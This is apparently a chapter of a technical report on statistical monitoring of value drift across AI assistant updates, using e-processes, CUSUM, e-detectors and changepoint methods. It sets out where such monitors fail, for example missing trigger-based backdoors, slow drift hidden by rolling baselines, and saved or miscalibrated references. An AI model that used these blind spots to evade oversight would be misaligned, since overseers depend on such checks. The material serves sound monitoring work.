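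The DISCO method tests claims as it searches. It corrects for the number of claims it has actually tested, whereas a comparable method had to correct for the largest number the budget permitted. DISCO found about 7 verified patterns per run on both text and images, compared with a little over 4 for the other method. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less.

Most of the improvement over the untested searches seems to come from testing claims at all. A version that tested each claim separately, with no correction for the number of claims, also had an estimated false discovery rate of about 1% on these tasks, but its rate exceeded the target in a simulation where real patterns were rare. Weekly updates to a stable assistant are probably closer to the simulation, because most proposed drifts will be false, so the recipe and cat results don't justify skipping the correction.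 The study also looked only for patterns in a single model, not for differences between two versions or changes in values.

A developer can still use this design. If the developer searches 500 possible drifts and tests ten of them on fresh items, the correction needs to cover only those ten. A correction for ten is too weak if the test reuses the answers from the search, because those ten were chosen as the most extreme of the 500 on the same answers.

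### Why selected effects shrink

Corrections limit false alarms, but the estimated size of a declared drift can still be inaccurate. Kaplan first measured an 18-point fall in self-interest, then a 12-point fall on new items, so the first estimate may have been inaccurate in this way.

A short calculation shows how much shrinkage to expect. The first interval, from 7 to 30 points, implies a standard error of about 6 points. Suppose the true fall was 12 points, or 2 standard errors. Estimates from repeated studies would average 12 points, but those significant at the 5% level, which requires more than 1.96 standard errors, would average 16.6. A Bonferroni correction over the seven dimensions of that run raises the threshold to 2.69 standard errors, and the estimates above it would average 19.7 points. A stricter correction therefore makes false alarms rarer but exaggerates the drifts that are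 still detected more. Kaplan's 18 points is about what this calculation predicts.

One case can't prove that selection was the cause. The two estimates differ by 6 points, roughly one standard error of their difference, so chance could explain the gap. The new items may also have been less revealing than the old ones.

More precise studies have less of this problem. With the new items, the standard error was a little over 2 points, so a true fall of 12 points would pass either threshold almost every time. Selecting only the results that pass would therefore exaggerate the fall very little.

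Wider intervals help only partly. If the developer detects drift in five of twelve dimensions using Benjamini-Hochberg, they can report intervals at the level 1 − 5 × 5%/12, or 97.9%, instead of 95%. These intervals extend 2.31 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and on average no more than about 5% of them miss the true drift. But they are still centred on the exaggerated estimates, so they don't replace a second estimate from new items.

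## Checking every update against a reference

The tests so far require the developer to fix the number of answers in advance. In practice, answers arrive in batches, and a developer may run the test early after a worrying score, or collect one more batch because the result is almost significant. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it raises the false-alarm rate even if each calculation is correct.

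Suppose the developer collects answers in five equal batches and, after each batch, tests all the answers so far at the 5% level. If the model has not changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 14%. The chance is 19% with ten batches and 32% with fifty, and if testing continues without limit, a false alarm is eventually certain. This happens because the estimated drift fluctuates as answers come in, and each test is another chance for it to exceed the threshold. A developer who stops at the first significant result never collects the later answers that would usually have brought the estimate back toward zero.

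*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on scores from an unchanged judge. A test repeated after each of about 240 scores raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another. An e-process, a measure of evidence designed for repeated looks, raised one on 3%. Richter and colleagues found less inflation. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated up to 160 times raised 4 false alarms in 72 runs, compared with 1 for their own method. Both samples contained responses to the same prompts, which probably made them more alike than the test assumes and hid some of the inflation.

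### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical trial statisticians have long handled this by fixing the number of looks beforehand and dividing the 5% among them. With five looks, a Bonferroni correction tests each at 1%, which sets the threshold at 2.58 standard errors. This is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method accounts for the overlap and lowers the threshold to 2.41 at every look.

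In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed using very little of the 5% false-alarm rate at the early looks. Their thresholds for five looks are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors. Only a very large drift can stop the study at the first look, but the last threshold is barely above the usual 1.96. For 80% power, this plan needs at most 3% more answers than a test with a single look, compared with 23% for Pocock's. Later error-spending methods let the developer fix how much of the 5% to use by each stage of data collection, so the exact times of the looks can change.

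These plans need an end set in advance, so they suit a release decision with a deadline but not an assistant that will receive updates for as long as it exists.

### A running bet against "no drift"

An e-process has no planned end. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the new version is no worse than the reference. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and draws one answer from each version to the same item. Let d be +1 if only the new version's answer violates the value, −1 if only the reference's answer does, and 0 otherwise. The developer then multiplies the wealth by

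1 + 0.5d,

and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. A short run might look like this:

| Pair | New version | Reference | d | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violates | complies | +1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | complies | complies | 0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | violates | complies | +1 | 2.25 |
| 4 | complies | violates | −1 | 1.13 |
| 5 | violates | violates | 0 | 1.13 |
| 6 | violates | complies | +1 | 1.69 |

Eight violations by the new version alone, with none by the reference alone, would take the wealth to 25.6 and trigger the alarm.

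If the new version is no worse, d averages zero or less on each new pair, whatever happened before. The average multiplier is then at most 1, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. Suppose the developer stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let p be the probability that it ever does. Wealth can't be negative, so the average final wealth is at least 20p. It is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

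The 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm applies to all the checks combined, however many the developer makes. The developer can also stop whenever an alarm looks unlikely. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) gives the example of stopping when the wealth drops below 0.1. An alarm stands even if later answers bring the wealth back down, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches the alarm threshold when nothing has changed.

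To see how quickly the test works, suppose the reference violates the value 5% of the time and the new version 15%, with the two answers in a pair independent. Only the new version violates it in 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% of pairs, and only the reference in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.1425 × ln 1.5 + 0.0425 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0283

per pair. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0283 ≈ 106 pairs. Single runs vary a good deal. Half of them raise the alarm within about 90 pairs, and 80% within about 160.

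The weekly check has only 30 items per dimension, so collecting 106 pairs means reusing items. If the developer picks each item at random from the list, the test is valid for the average violation rate over those 30 items. Extending the result to other items the developer might have written would require a new item for every pair.

### The price of looking at any time

A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs 112 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise. The e-process needs about 160, roughly 40% more, but it stops early when the drift is large. The table compares the two tests at several violation rates in the new version, with the reference at 5%. The e-process figures are rough averages. The best bet replaces 0.5 with the multiplier that makes the wealth grow fastest.

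| New version's violation rate | Pairs with a bet of 0.5 | Pairs with the best bet | Fixed-size test, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | often no alarm | 1,680 (bet 0.18) | 1,745 |
| 10% | 409 | 328 (bet 0.36) | 344 |
| 15% | 106 | 105 (bet 0.54) | 112 |
| 30% | 33 | 27 (bet 0.78) | 30 |

A fixed test planned for a rise to 10% uses 344 pairs even if the rate has jumped to 30%. An e-process with a bet of 0.36 would detect that jump after about 42 pairs.

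In the top row, at 7%, a bet of 0.5 is a bad choice. It loses more from the reference's violations than it gains from the new version's, and the alarm comes only about a third of the time, however long the test runs. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that an e-process can be valid and still have no power. Rather than fix the bet, Li sets it to the average of the earlier differences divided by the average of their squares. For the d used here, this is the best bet once there is enough data to estimate the averages. The bet must depend only on earlier pairs, since a developer who sees the answers first can always choose a bet that wins.

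*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for detecting errors and harmful content in mathematical solutions and conversations as models write them. A simple threshold, set with labelled examples, was competitive with two monitors based on e-processes and raised its alarms earlier. One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit for one model at two settings, perhaps because it had to estimate probabilities from the examples.

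Li's comparison found the opposite. A classical detector with a calibrated threshold caught a mild change of judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, while the e-process caught it in 97% and 83%. Unlike Li, Schirmer and colleagues monitored single outputs, which end quickly. A threshold calibrated on sequences of one length has no guarantee on longer ones, so their result is weaker evidence about a check that continues for years.

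### Learning the bet from the scores

The auditing test of Richter and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025, uses the same idea but lets a small neural network choose the bets. For each new prompt, it works as follows:

1. Send the prompt to the reference version and the new version, and give each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1. Call the scores b and b′.
2. Compute the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where φ is the network's current betting function and ε is the tolerance.
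3. Multiply the wealth by S, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 20.
4. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far, so that it would have made the past wealth grow as fast as possible, and go on to the next prompt.

The value of φ stays strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't become negative. If φ were +0.25 for every answer that complies and −0.25 for every violation, and ε were zero, S would equal 1 + 0.5d, as in the earlier example. A trained network may also detect a change that leaves the average the same, by learning that the new version gives fewer middling scores and more extreme ones.

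Dividing by exp(ε) provides the tolerance. The paper defines the distance between the two distributions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed betting function can produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator of S averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than exp(ε), the expected wealth can't grow and Ville's inequality still applies.

Richter and colleagues also claim that, if the network learns well enough, the test will eventually detect any distance greater than ε. This holds when ε is zero but not in general. With yes-or-no scores, the distance is close to the change in the violation rate, so a developer might choose ε = 0.05 to allow a change of 5 points. A rise from 5% to 15% is twice that, but the best bet adds only 0.0285 per pair to the logarithm of the wealth while the tolerance subtracts 0.05, so the wealth shrinks. The violation rate would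 have to reach nearly 20% before the test reliably detected the change.

A developer should therefore choose ε by running the test on known changes rather than reading it as percentage points. The paper estimates distance using the geometric mean of the betting scores, which measures how fast the wealth grows. On that scale, for a yes-or-no score that starts at 5%, a tolerance of 0.0038 corresponds to a rise to about 8%, and 0.076 to about 24%.

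### What the auditing test caught

The experiments used three safety-trained models: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The team fine-tuned each on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints (copies of the model) during training. They used Perspective API to score the answers for toxicity.

With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the originals in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect checkpoints that had moved further. When both sets of answers came from the same original model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of 11%. The team got better evidence by comparing each of the ten Llama checkpoints with itself, which produced about 2 false alarms in 240 runs.

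To try out tolerances, they fine-tuned Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation or turning code into text. All five versions became more toxic. One that had trained partly on detecting stereotypes was more toxic than a version tuned to refuse fewer requests. They tested tolerances from 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the original model's sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance to the version tuned to refuse fewer requests. The test flagged all five versions in every run at the strictest tolerance and almost none at the loosest.

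At two tolerances where one version should have passed, the test flagged it in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%). The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a rate of 5%. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so this result would not be unusual at that rate. The version's true distance from the reference is also only an estimate, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

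A tolerance based on a harmless change also depends on how much that change affects the model. In a translation test, the team set the tolerance to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The tolerance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a better translator after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. The tolerance for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 0.0604, and ten comparisons with another model detected no difference after up to 600 prompts.

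Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, both versions produce the same scores and there is no difference to bet on. Random noise in the scoring is less serious. When the researchers added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

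### Intervals that stay valid

The developer can use the wealth to decide when to raise an alarm, but it doesn't measure how large the drift is. For that, the developer can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true drift. The 95% guarantee of an ordinary interval holds only for a moment fixed in advance.

One way to build such a sequence is to run an e-process against every possible size of drift. The interval at any moment contains the sizes whose e-process has not yet reached 20. Xie recommends such methods for language models because people prompt them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively.

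These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. A common version for normally distributed data extends about 3.04 standard errors on each side at the sample size where it is narrowest, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. For the 4-point fall in acceptance of oversight, with a standard error of 3 points, the interval would run from −13.1 to +5.1 instead of −9.9 to +1.9. Matching the ordinary width would take 2.4 times as many items. But the developer could keep adding items and approve the update as soon as the whole interval lay within the tolerance.

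### Twelve bets at once

The auditing test can handle several behaviour scores at once, but only with the same tolerance for all of them. For separate tolerances, Richter and colleagues suggest parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction. With twelve dimensions, each process would have to reach 12/0.05 = 240 instead of 20. Detecting the example rise from 5% to 15% then takes about 194 pairs instead of 106.

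The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, or e-BH, lowers this threshold when several dimensions drift together. The developer sorts the twelve wealths from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least 240/k, and declares drift in the k dimensions with the largest wealths. Suppose the wealths are 400, 130, 90, 85 and 30, with the rest below 5. The fourth is above 240/4 = 60 and the fifth is below 240/5 = 48, so the developer declares four drifts, compared with one under Bonferroni.

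Wang and Ramdas proved in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) that the e-value version, unlike the p-value version, controls the false discovery rate however the dimensions are related. The developer can also decide where to collect more answers as the results come in, for example by moving queries from a dimension whose wealth has collapsed to one whose wealth is rising. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee still holds under such choices.

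Stopping based on the combined evidence from all twelve processes can create a problem. As Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, data from one process can then reveal the future of another. For example, if the judge scores one batch of answers for honesty on Monday and for oversight on Tuesday, Monday's scores could help predict how Tuesday's bets will turn out. The developer can avoid this by updating all twelve processes together, with newly sampled answers each time.

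A declared drift can also disappear. If the third and fourth wealths in the example fell to 70 and 50, only two drifts would remain. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that nobody should lose a discovery by collecting more data, and consider using the highest wealth each process has reached. This keeps the false discovery rate within its limit when the processes are independent, as they roughly are if each dimension has its own items. When the processes are dependent, the rate can exceed the limit, though in their example it did so by only about 8%.

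Their general solution is to shrink the highest wealth before applying e-BH, for instance by taking its square root and subtracting 1. A process's wealth then has to reach about 58,000 to count as 240. This doubles the number of pairs needed, from 194 to about 387, so it is worth doing only if the dimensions share answers and a disappearing alarm would cause serious problems.

### Carrying evidence from one update to the next

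A developer can keep one process running through all the updates, so the 5% limit covers the product's whole life. The versions may differ from week to week as long as none is worse than the reference. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from a weaker one that assumes the source of the data never changes.

However, the wealth shrinks in weeks when nothing changes. If both versions violate the value 5% of the time, a week of 150 pairs at a bet of 0.5 typically divides the wealth by about 8. After ten such weeks, about a billionth of it is left. A rise to 15% would then take about 830 pairs to detect, or more than five weeks. Resetting the wealth to 1 each week brings this back to 106 pairs, but every new process has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, which allows an average of up to 2.6 false alarms a year.

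A compromise is to start a new process every week with a share of the original stake. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the fact that a weighted sum of e-processes is also an e-process. If the shares are the fractions used for LORD (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on), the 5% limit holds for the total. The process that starts after ten quiet weeks has a share of 1/132, so it has to multiply its stake by 2,640. This takes about 278 pairs, or two weeks. (Detectors built for an unknown moment of change restart themselves.)

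### Why the reference should stay fixed

Even with e-processes, slow drift can go unnoticed if the developer compares each version only with the previous one, because many small changes add up. Suppose violations start at 5% and rise by half a percentage point a week. By the twentieth week, the rate is 15%, and a comparison with the original reference detects the rise with less than a week's worth of pairs. Detecting the half-point change between neighbouring versions would take about 24,000 pairs, or three years of weekly checks, even with the best possible bet.

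A tolerance makes this worse. If the developer allows 2 points of drift per update and then adopts each new version as the reference, 52 updates could add up to 104 points, so the tolerance doesn't limit total drift. Regulators worry about this problem, called bio-creep, in medical software.

If the developer deliberately makes the assistant less deferential, every later comparison with a fixed reference will show a drift in deference. Xie also notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that keep learning. The developer can approve a new reference, but only after a full safety review, and should record how far it has moved from the original so that approved changes don't add up unnoticed either. The developer can compare each update with both the original and the previous version, giving each comparison half of the error budget and an alarm threshold of 40. A jump from the previous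 version points to the latest update as the cause.

The reference model also has to remain available, because relying on saved answers can break the guarantee of an e-process. Suppose the true violation rate is 5%, but only 4 of the 150 saved reference answers are violations. A sample of that size will contain 4 or fewer violations about one time in eight. An unchanged model will then seem worse than the reference every week, and at a bet of 0.5, the wealth reaches 20 after about nine weeks on average. Collecting more new answers doesn't help, because the error is in the saved ones. If a provider has retired the reference version, an outsider has to allow for this error separately, and it limits how small a drift the outsider can detect.

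Saved scores are vulnerable to changes in the judge too. To detect them, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The model under test can't affect those answers, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 labelled answers and one rescored after every five new items, a second e-process detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 labelled answers and one rescored after every twenty items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

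## Finding when drift began

A monitor tracking a stream of updates has to find a change that could have started at any time, and a long stable record can hide it. Suppose the assistant violates a value in 5% of its answers for 40 weeks and then in 10%. After two weeks at the new rate, the average over the whole record is only 5.2%. A single e-process has the same weakness, because its wealth shrinks in every week without drift. Changepoint methods avoid this by considering every possible start date, so that old evidence of stability doesn't count against a recent change.

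### CUSUM by hand

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The developer names the normal violation rate, here 5%, and a rate worth detecting, say 10%. Each answer then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more probable it is at 10% than at 5%. A violation scores ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693, and a clean answer scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. The developer keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

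Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score of answer n).

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Ten answers might go like this:

| Answer | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | −0.054 | 0 |
| 2 | clean | −0.054 | 0 |
| 3 | violation | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 | clean | −0.054 | 0.639 |
| 5 | clean | −0.054 | 0.585 |
| 6 | violation | +0.693 | 1.278 |
| 7 | clean | −0.054 | 1.224 |
| 8 | clean | −0.054 | 1.170 |
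| 9 | violation | +0.693 | 1.863 |
| 10 | clean | −0.054 | 1.809 |

The floor at zero keeps a long stable period from hiding a later change. Without it, 40 stable weeks of 150 answers each would bring the total to about −100, and it would take another 4,850 answers at the new rate to return to zero. With the floor, the total always equals the evidence since the best-supported start date, so the last time it was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. In the table, that is just after answer 2.

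### Run length and delay

The threshold sets the average run length, which is the average number of answers before a false alarm. At 150 answers a week, an average run length of 10,000 answers means a false alarm about every 67 weeks. CUSUM's false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, so there is about a 10% chance of one in the first 1,000 answers.

An average run length can also be badly misleading. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) constructs a monitor that meets its target average but usually alarms at once. For a target of 10,000 answers, such a monitor could raise a false alarm on the first answer 99% of the time and otherwise run for a million answers. A developer should look at the whole distribution of false-alarm times, or at least at the chance of a false alarm within the first few months.

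Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. Gary Lorden proposed measuring it in the worst case, when the data before the change leave the monitor slowest to raise an alarm. For CUSUM, that happens when its running total is zero at the time of the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length, if the distributions before and after the change are known.

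How long the delay lasts depends on how much evidence each answer brings. After a rise to 10%, the average score is

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates. Lorden's approximation divides the logarithm of the average run length by it:

ln(10,000) / 0.0207 ≈ 450 answers,

or three weeks of checks.

The approximation is meant for very long run lengths, and here it is too pessimistic. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000, but the true figure would be over 700,000. A threshold of a little under 5 is enough to reach 10,000, and it reduces the delay to about 200 answers. The developer can find such a threshold by simulating an unchanged model. Lorden's formula is more useful for seeing how average run length and delay trade off. Doubling the average run length adds only about 34 answers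 to the delay.

Waiting for the next check also delays detection. If a developer checks one live conversation in every 100, a change just after a check goes unobserved for 99 conversations, whatever statistical method the developer uses. Cao shows that this wait adds to the time needed to gather evidence, unless something else, such as a visible shift in users' requests, prompts an extra check.

### Steps, slides and changes of unknown size

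A CUSUM tuned to 10% works best if the violation rate jumps to about 10%. Its total tends to climb only when the rate is above 7.2%, so after a rise to 7%, an alarm depends on chance runs of violations and takes about 850 answers. After a rise to 20%, an alarm takes about 50 answers.

The Shiryaev-Roberts method uses the same evidence but adds it up over all possible start dates instead of taking the best one. Its recursion is

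Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1),

where Lₙ is 2 for a violation and 0.947 for a clean answer. An alarm threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 without any simulation, and the method isn't nearly as conservative at that threshold as CUSUM. In the running example the delay is roughly 250 answers, against 410 for CUSUM with the equivalent threshold of 9.2.

A developer can use an exponentially weighted moving average without guessing the size of the change. Each week, the new average might be 20% of the new violation rate plus 80% of the old average. If the rate jumps from 5% to 10%, the average rises to 6.0%, 6.8% and then 7.4%. With 150 answers a week, an alarm limit three standard deviations above the 5% baseline is 6.8%, so the alarm would typically come after about two weeks. If the rate instead rose by half a percentage point a week, the alarm would come after about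 seven weeks. The average is also easy to read on a chart, which shows a gradual rise before the average reaches the limit.

A generalised likelihood ratio estimates the size of the change from the data. For every possible start date, it multiplies the number of answers since then by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their violation rate and 5%. Suppose 8 of the last 40 answers were violations, and 17 of the last 150. The shorter stretch gives 5.6 and the longer one 4.7, so a recent, large change fits the data better. The drawback is that the number of start dates to check keeps growing. Limiting the search to a recent window fixes that, but Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the developer doesn't know.

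| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | A step of roughly known size | Slow when the step is smaller than planned |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | The same, when the developer wants a guaranteed run length without simulation | The developer still has to name a size |
| Exponentially weighted average | A slow slide | Older scores dilute a sudden change |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | A change of unknown size | Heavy computation, or a window that may be the wrong length |

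In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) cites a benchmark of drift detectors, covering more than 2,700 configurations, in which none was best for all types and speeds of drift. He also warns that gradual drift can stay below alarm thresholds for a long time. A developer worried about both sudden and gradual drift could reasonably run two monitors, one for each, and split the acceptable false alarm rate equally between them.

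### E-detectors

The classical methods require a model of how scores are distributed before the change, which is simple for yes-or-no answers but not for a judge's grades. E-detectors don't require one. At every answer, the developer starts a new e-process with a value of 1. The e-detector is the sum of all the e-processes' current values (the Shiryaev-Roberts version) or the largest of them (the CUSUM version).

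Each answer adds one new stake. If nothing has changed, no bet gains wealth on average, so the expected total can't exceed the expected number of answers. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 10,000, so the expected number of answers before a false alarm is at least 10,000.

The method requires little more than that the bets be fair or unfavourable before the change. For scores between 0 and 1, it is enough that the expected score before the change, given everything seen so far, never exceeds a stated limit. The scores can be grades or probabilities, and their distribution can vary from week to week. Shin and colleagues applied the method to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin before any improvement was at most −1. They set the average run length to at least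 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons, and the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

The weekly assistant can reuse the bet on pairs of answers from the new version and the reference, where d is +1 if only the new version violates the value and −1 if only the reference does. The e-detector is then

Mₙ = (1 + 0.5d) × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

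Because the reference answers the same items each time, the developer doesn't need to know its violation rate.

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so when the size of the change is unknown, the developer can average five, each tuned to a different size. If only one grows, it has to reach 50,000 instead of 10,000 to trigger the alarm, which adds ln(5)/0.0207, or about 78 answers, to the delay for a rise to 10%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and on how far apart the distributions before and after the change are.

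### Learning what to watch

All these methods monitor a score chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the score during monitoring. Before each new text arrives, the method estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate the texts before and after that date. It then bets that the classifier will score the new text higher than it scores a calibration set of texts from before monitoring began. The bet uses only earlier texts, so learning the score doesn't invalidate it.

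Some versions learned from embeddings. Another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. In a test where the share of such reviews rose from 52% to 88%, this version detected the change faster than any other method except a benchmark that was given the answer. A fixed monitor given a written description of the actual change was slow, apparently because the description translated into a poor direction in the embedding space.

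The team also tested the monitors on a real update to an AI scribe, which drafts doctors' notes, in the rheumatology department of a San Francisco hospital system. Every adaptive monitor detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The monitors based on embeddings did best, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The yes-or-no questions were more useful for explaining the change. In one stream, the share of edits that removed unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%, which agrees with what the doctors reported.

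This is encouraging evidence for finding changes that nobody named in advance, but it comes from only one real update, on a known date. The team built its test streams by drawing repeatedly from the same 490 notes. A change in the doctors' habits could also look like a change in the scribe, because the team monitored the doctors' edits. None of the three datasets concerned values.

### Looking back over a finished record

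An alarm comes some time after the change. To date the change, the developer can go back over the record and look for the split that fits it best. Suppose 12 weekly checks of 150 answers each found these numbers of violations:

7, 8, 6, 9, 7, 8, 7, 14, 16, 13, 15, 17.

For each possible split, the developer works out how much the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data) improves when the weeks before and after have separate rates:

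| Last week before the change | Rate before | Rate after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 5.9 |
| 7 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 8.4 |
| 8 | 5.5% | 10.2% | 6.3 |
| 9 | 6.1% | 10.0% | 3.7 |

The best split comes after week 7, so the drift probably began with the update in week 8.

Segmentation extends this to several changes. Every extra changepoint improves the fit, and twelve separate weekly rates would fit perfectly, so the method applies a penalty for each changepoint. If the rate had never changed, there would be less than a 5% chance that the best of the eleven possible splits would improve the log-likelihood by more than 4.0, so 4 is a reasonable penalty here. The improvement from the split after week 7 easily exceeds this penalty. Adding a second split improves the fit by only about 0.2, so the developer should report one change.

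A 95% interval for the date contains every split that fits nearly as well as the best one. The usual large-sample cut-off is a difference in fit of about 3.7. This cut-off keeps the splits after weeks 6, 7 and 8 and narrowly excludes the one after week 5, so the new behaviour could have begun with the update in week 7, 8 or 9.

That interval assumes the developer decided beforehand to stop after 12 weeks. If an alarm ended the record, the same run of violations that set off the alarm also influences the estimated date. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, give an interval that allows for this and works with any detector. They test each candidate date. If the answers before it already look drifted, the change probably came earlier, and if the answers after it still look normal, the change probably came later. The interval contains the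 dates that neither kind of evidence rules out.

Their 95% guarantee applies only when the alarm came after a real change. They prove that no interval of past dates can avoid this condition if the detector eventually raises a false alarm, because after a false alarm the true date is still in the future or doesn't exist. The condition also makes the tests stricter for later dates. With an average run length of 10,000, an unchanged model has about a 61% chance of reaching answer 5,000 without an alarm, so the test of that date uses a 3% significance level instead of 5%. In simulations, the intervals covered the true date slightly more often than promised, while an older method designed for CUSUM covered it less often than promised. The basic method requires the distribution before the change to be known, and the version for an unknown distribution needs further assumptions.

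### Updates as candidate dates

A developer who knows when each update went out can limit the search to those dates. The model is fixed between updates, so drift in the record above has 11 possible start dates instead of 1,799 (one for each gap between neighbouring answers). If the release notes show that only two of the updates changed the model itself, the developer can test just those two, and the improvement needed falls from about 4.0 to 2.5. The developer has to draw up the list from the release notes, not from the chart of scores.

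The developer should still run the unrestricted search. If the best date falls between updates, something else may have changed, such as the judge. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations that records the date, the judge's identity, the scores and the number of items after each run. A log like this gives the developer a second list of candidate dates.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers while its address stays the same. Outsiders therefore often have no list of these changes and have to search every date for the start of drift.

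### What breaks the guarantees

**Correlated scores.** If the developer enters the five answers to each item into CUSUM one after another, a single item that the model always fails adds 5 × 0.693 = 3.5 to the total, against a threshold just under 5. E-detectors allow some dependence, but not this kind, because after two violations on an item, the next answer to it has much more than a 5% chance of being a violation. To avoid this, the developer can draw an item at random for each answer or enter one average score per item. Correlation also makes the change harder to date. With a design effect of 3, the improvement of 8.4 in the example shrinks to about 2.8, which is below the penalty.

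If the scores come from live conversations, a change in the mix of prompts can trigger an alarm even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the assistant violates a value in 2% of ordinary conversations and 20% of difficult ones. If the share of difficult conversations rises from 17% to 44%, the overall rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A change in the inputs also doesn't show whether the risk has risen or fallen. Cao took a model that predicts incomes in California and applied it to two places whose populations differed from California's by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Monitoring only the prompts isn't enough, because the model can change while the prompts stay the same. In Solozobov's experiment on fraud data, monitors without access to outcomes missed every change of that kind. Scoring the model on a fixed list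 of items prevents false alarms from a changing mix of prompts. For live conversations, the developer can monitor each type of request separately.

CUSUM, like an e-process, can be unreliable when its baseline rate is estimated from too few reference answers. If the true violation rate is 5% but the reference set happens to contain only 4 violations in 150 answers (2.7%), a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the estimated rate will raise a false alarm after about 400 answers on average instead of 10,000.

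Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, a calibration set of 30 texts kept the average run length at or above its target, and a set of 10 failed only at the longest target, 10,000. But those averages cover many calibration sets, and a few very long runs can offset many short ones. They also checked the distribution of false-alarm times for a target of 300, which was close to ideal with 30 texts, while smaller sets made some alarms come earlier. A developer has only one calibration set, and should make it much larger than 30 texts if the monitor is to run for years.

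**A baseline that adapts to the drift.** A rolling baseline has the same weakness as comparing each version only with the previous one. If it averages the previous four weeks, a jump no longer shows after four weeks, and a slide of half a point a week never produces a gap of more than 1.25 points. *MOSS* computes baselines over two windows of past runs, partly to catch gradual decay. A fixed reference can also mislead if the developer recorded it after drift had already begun.

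### A threshold tuned on one model

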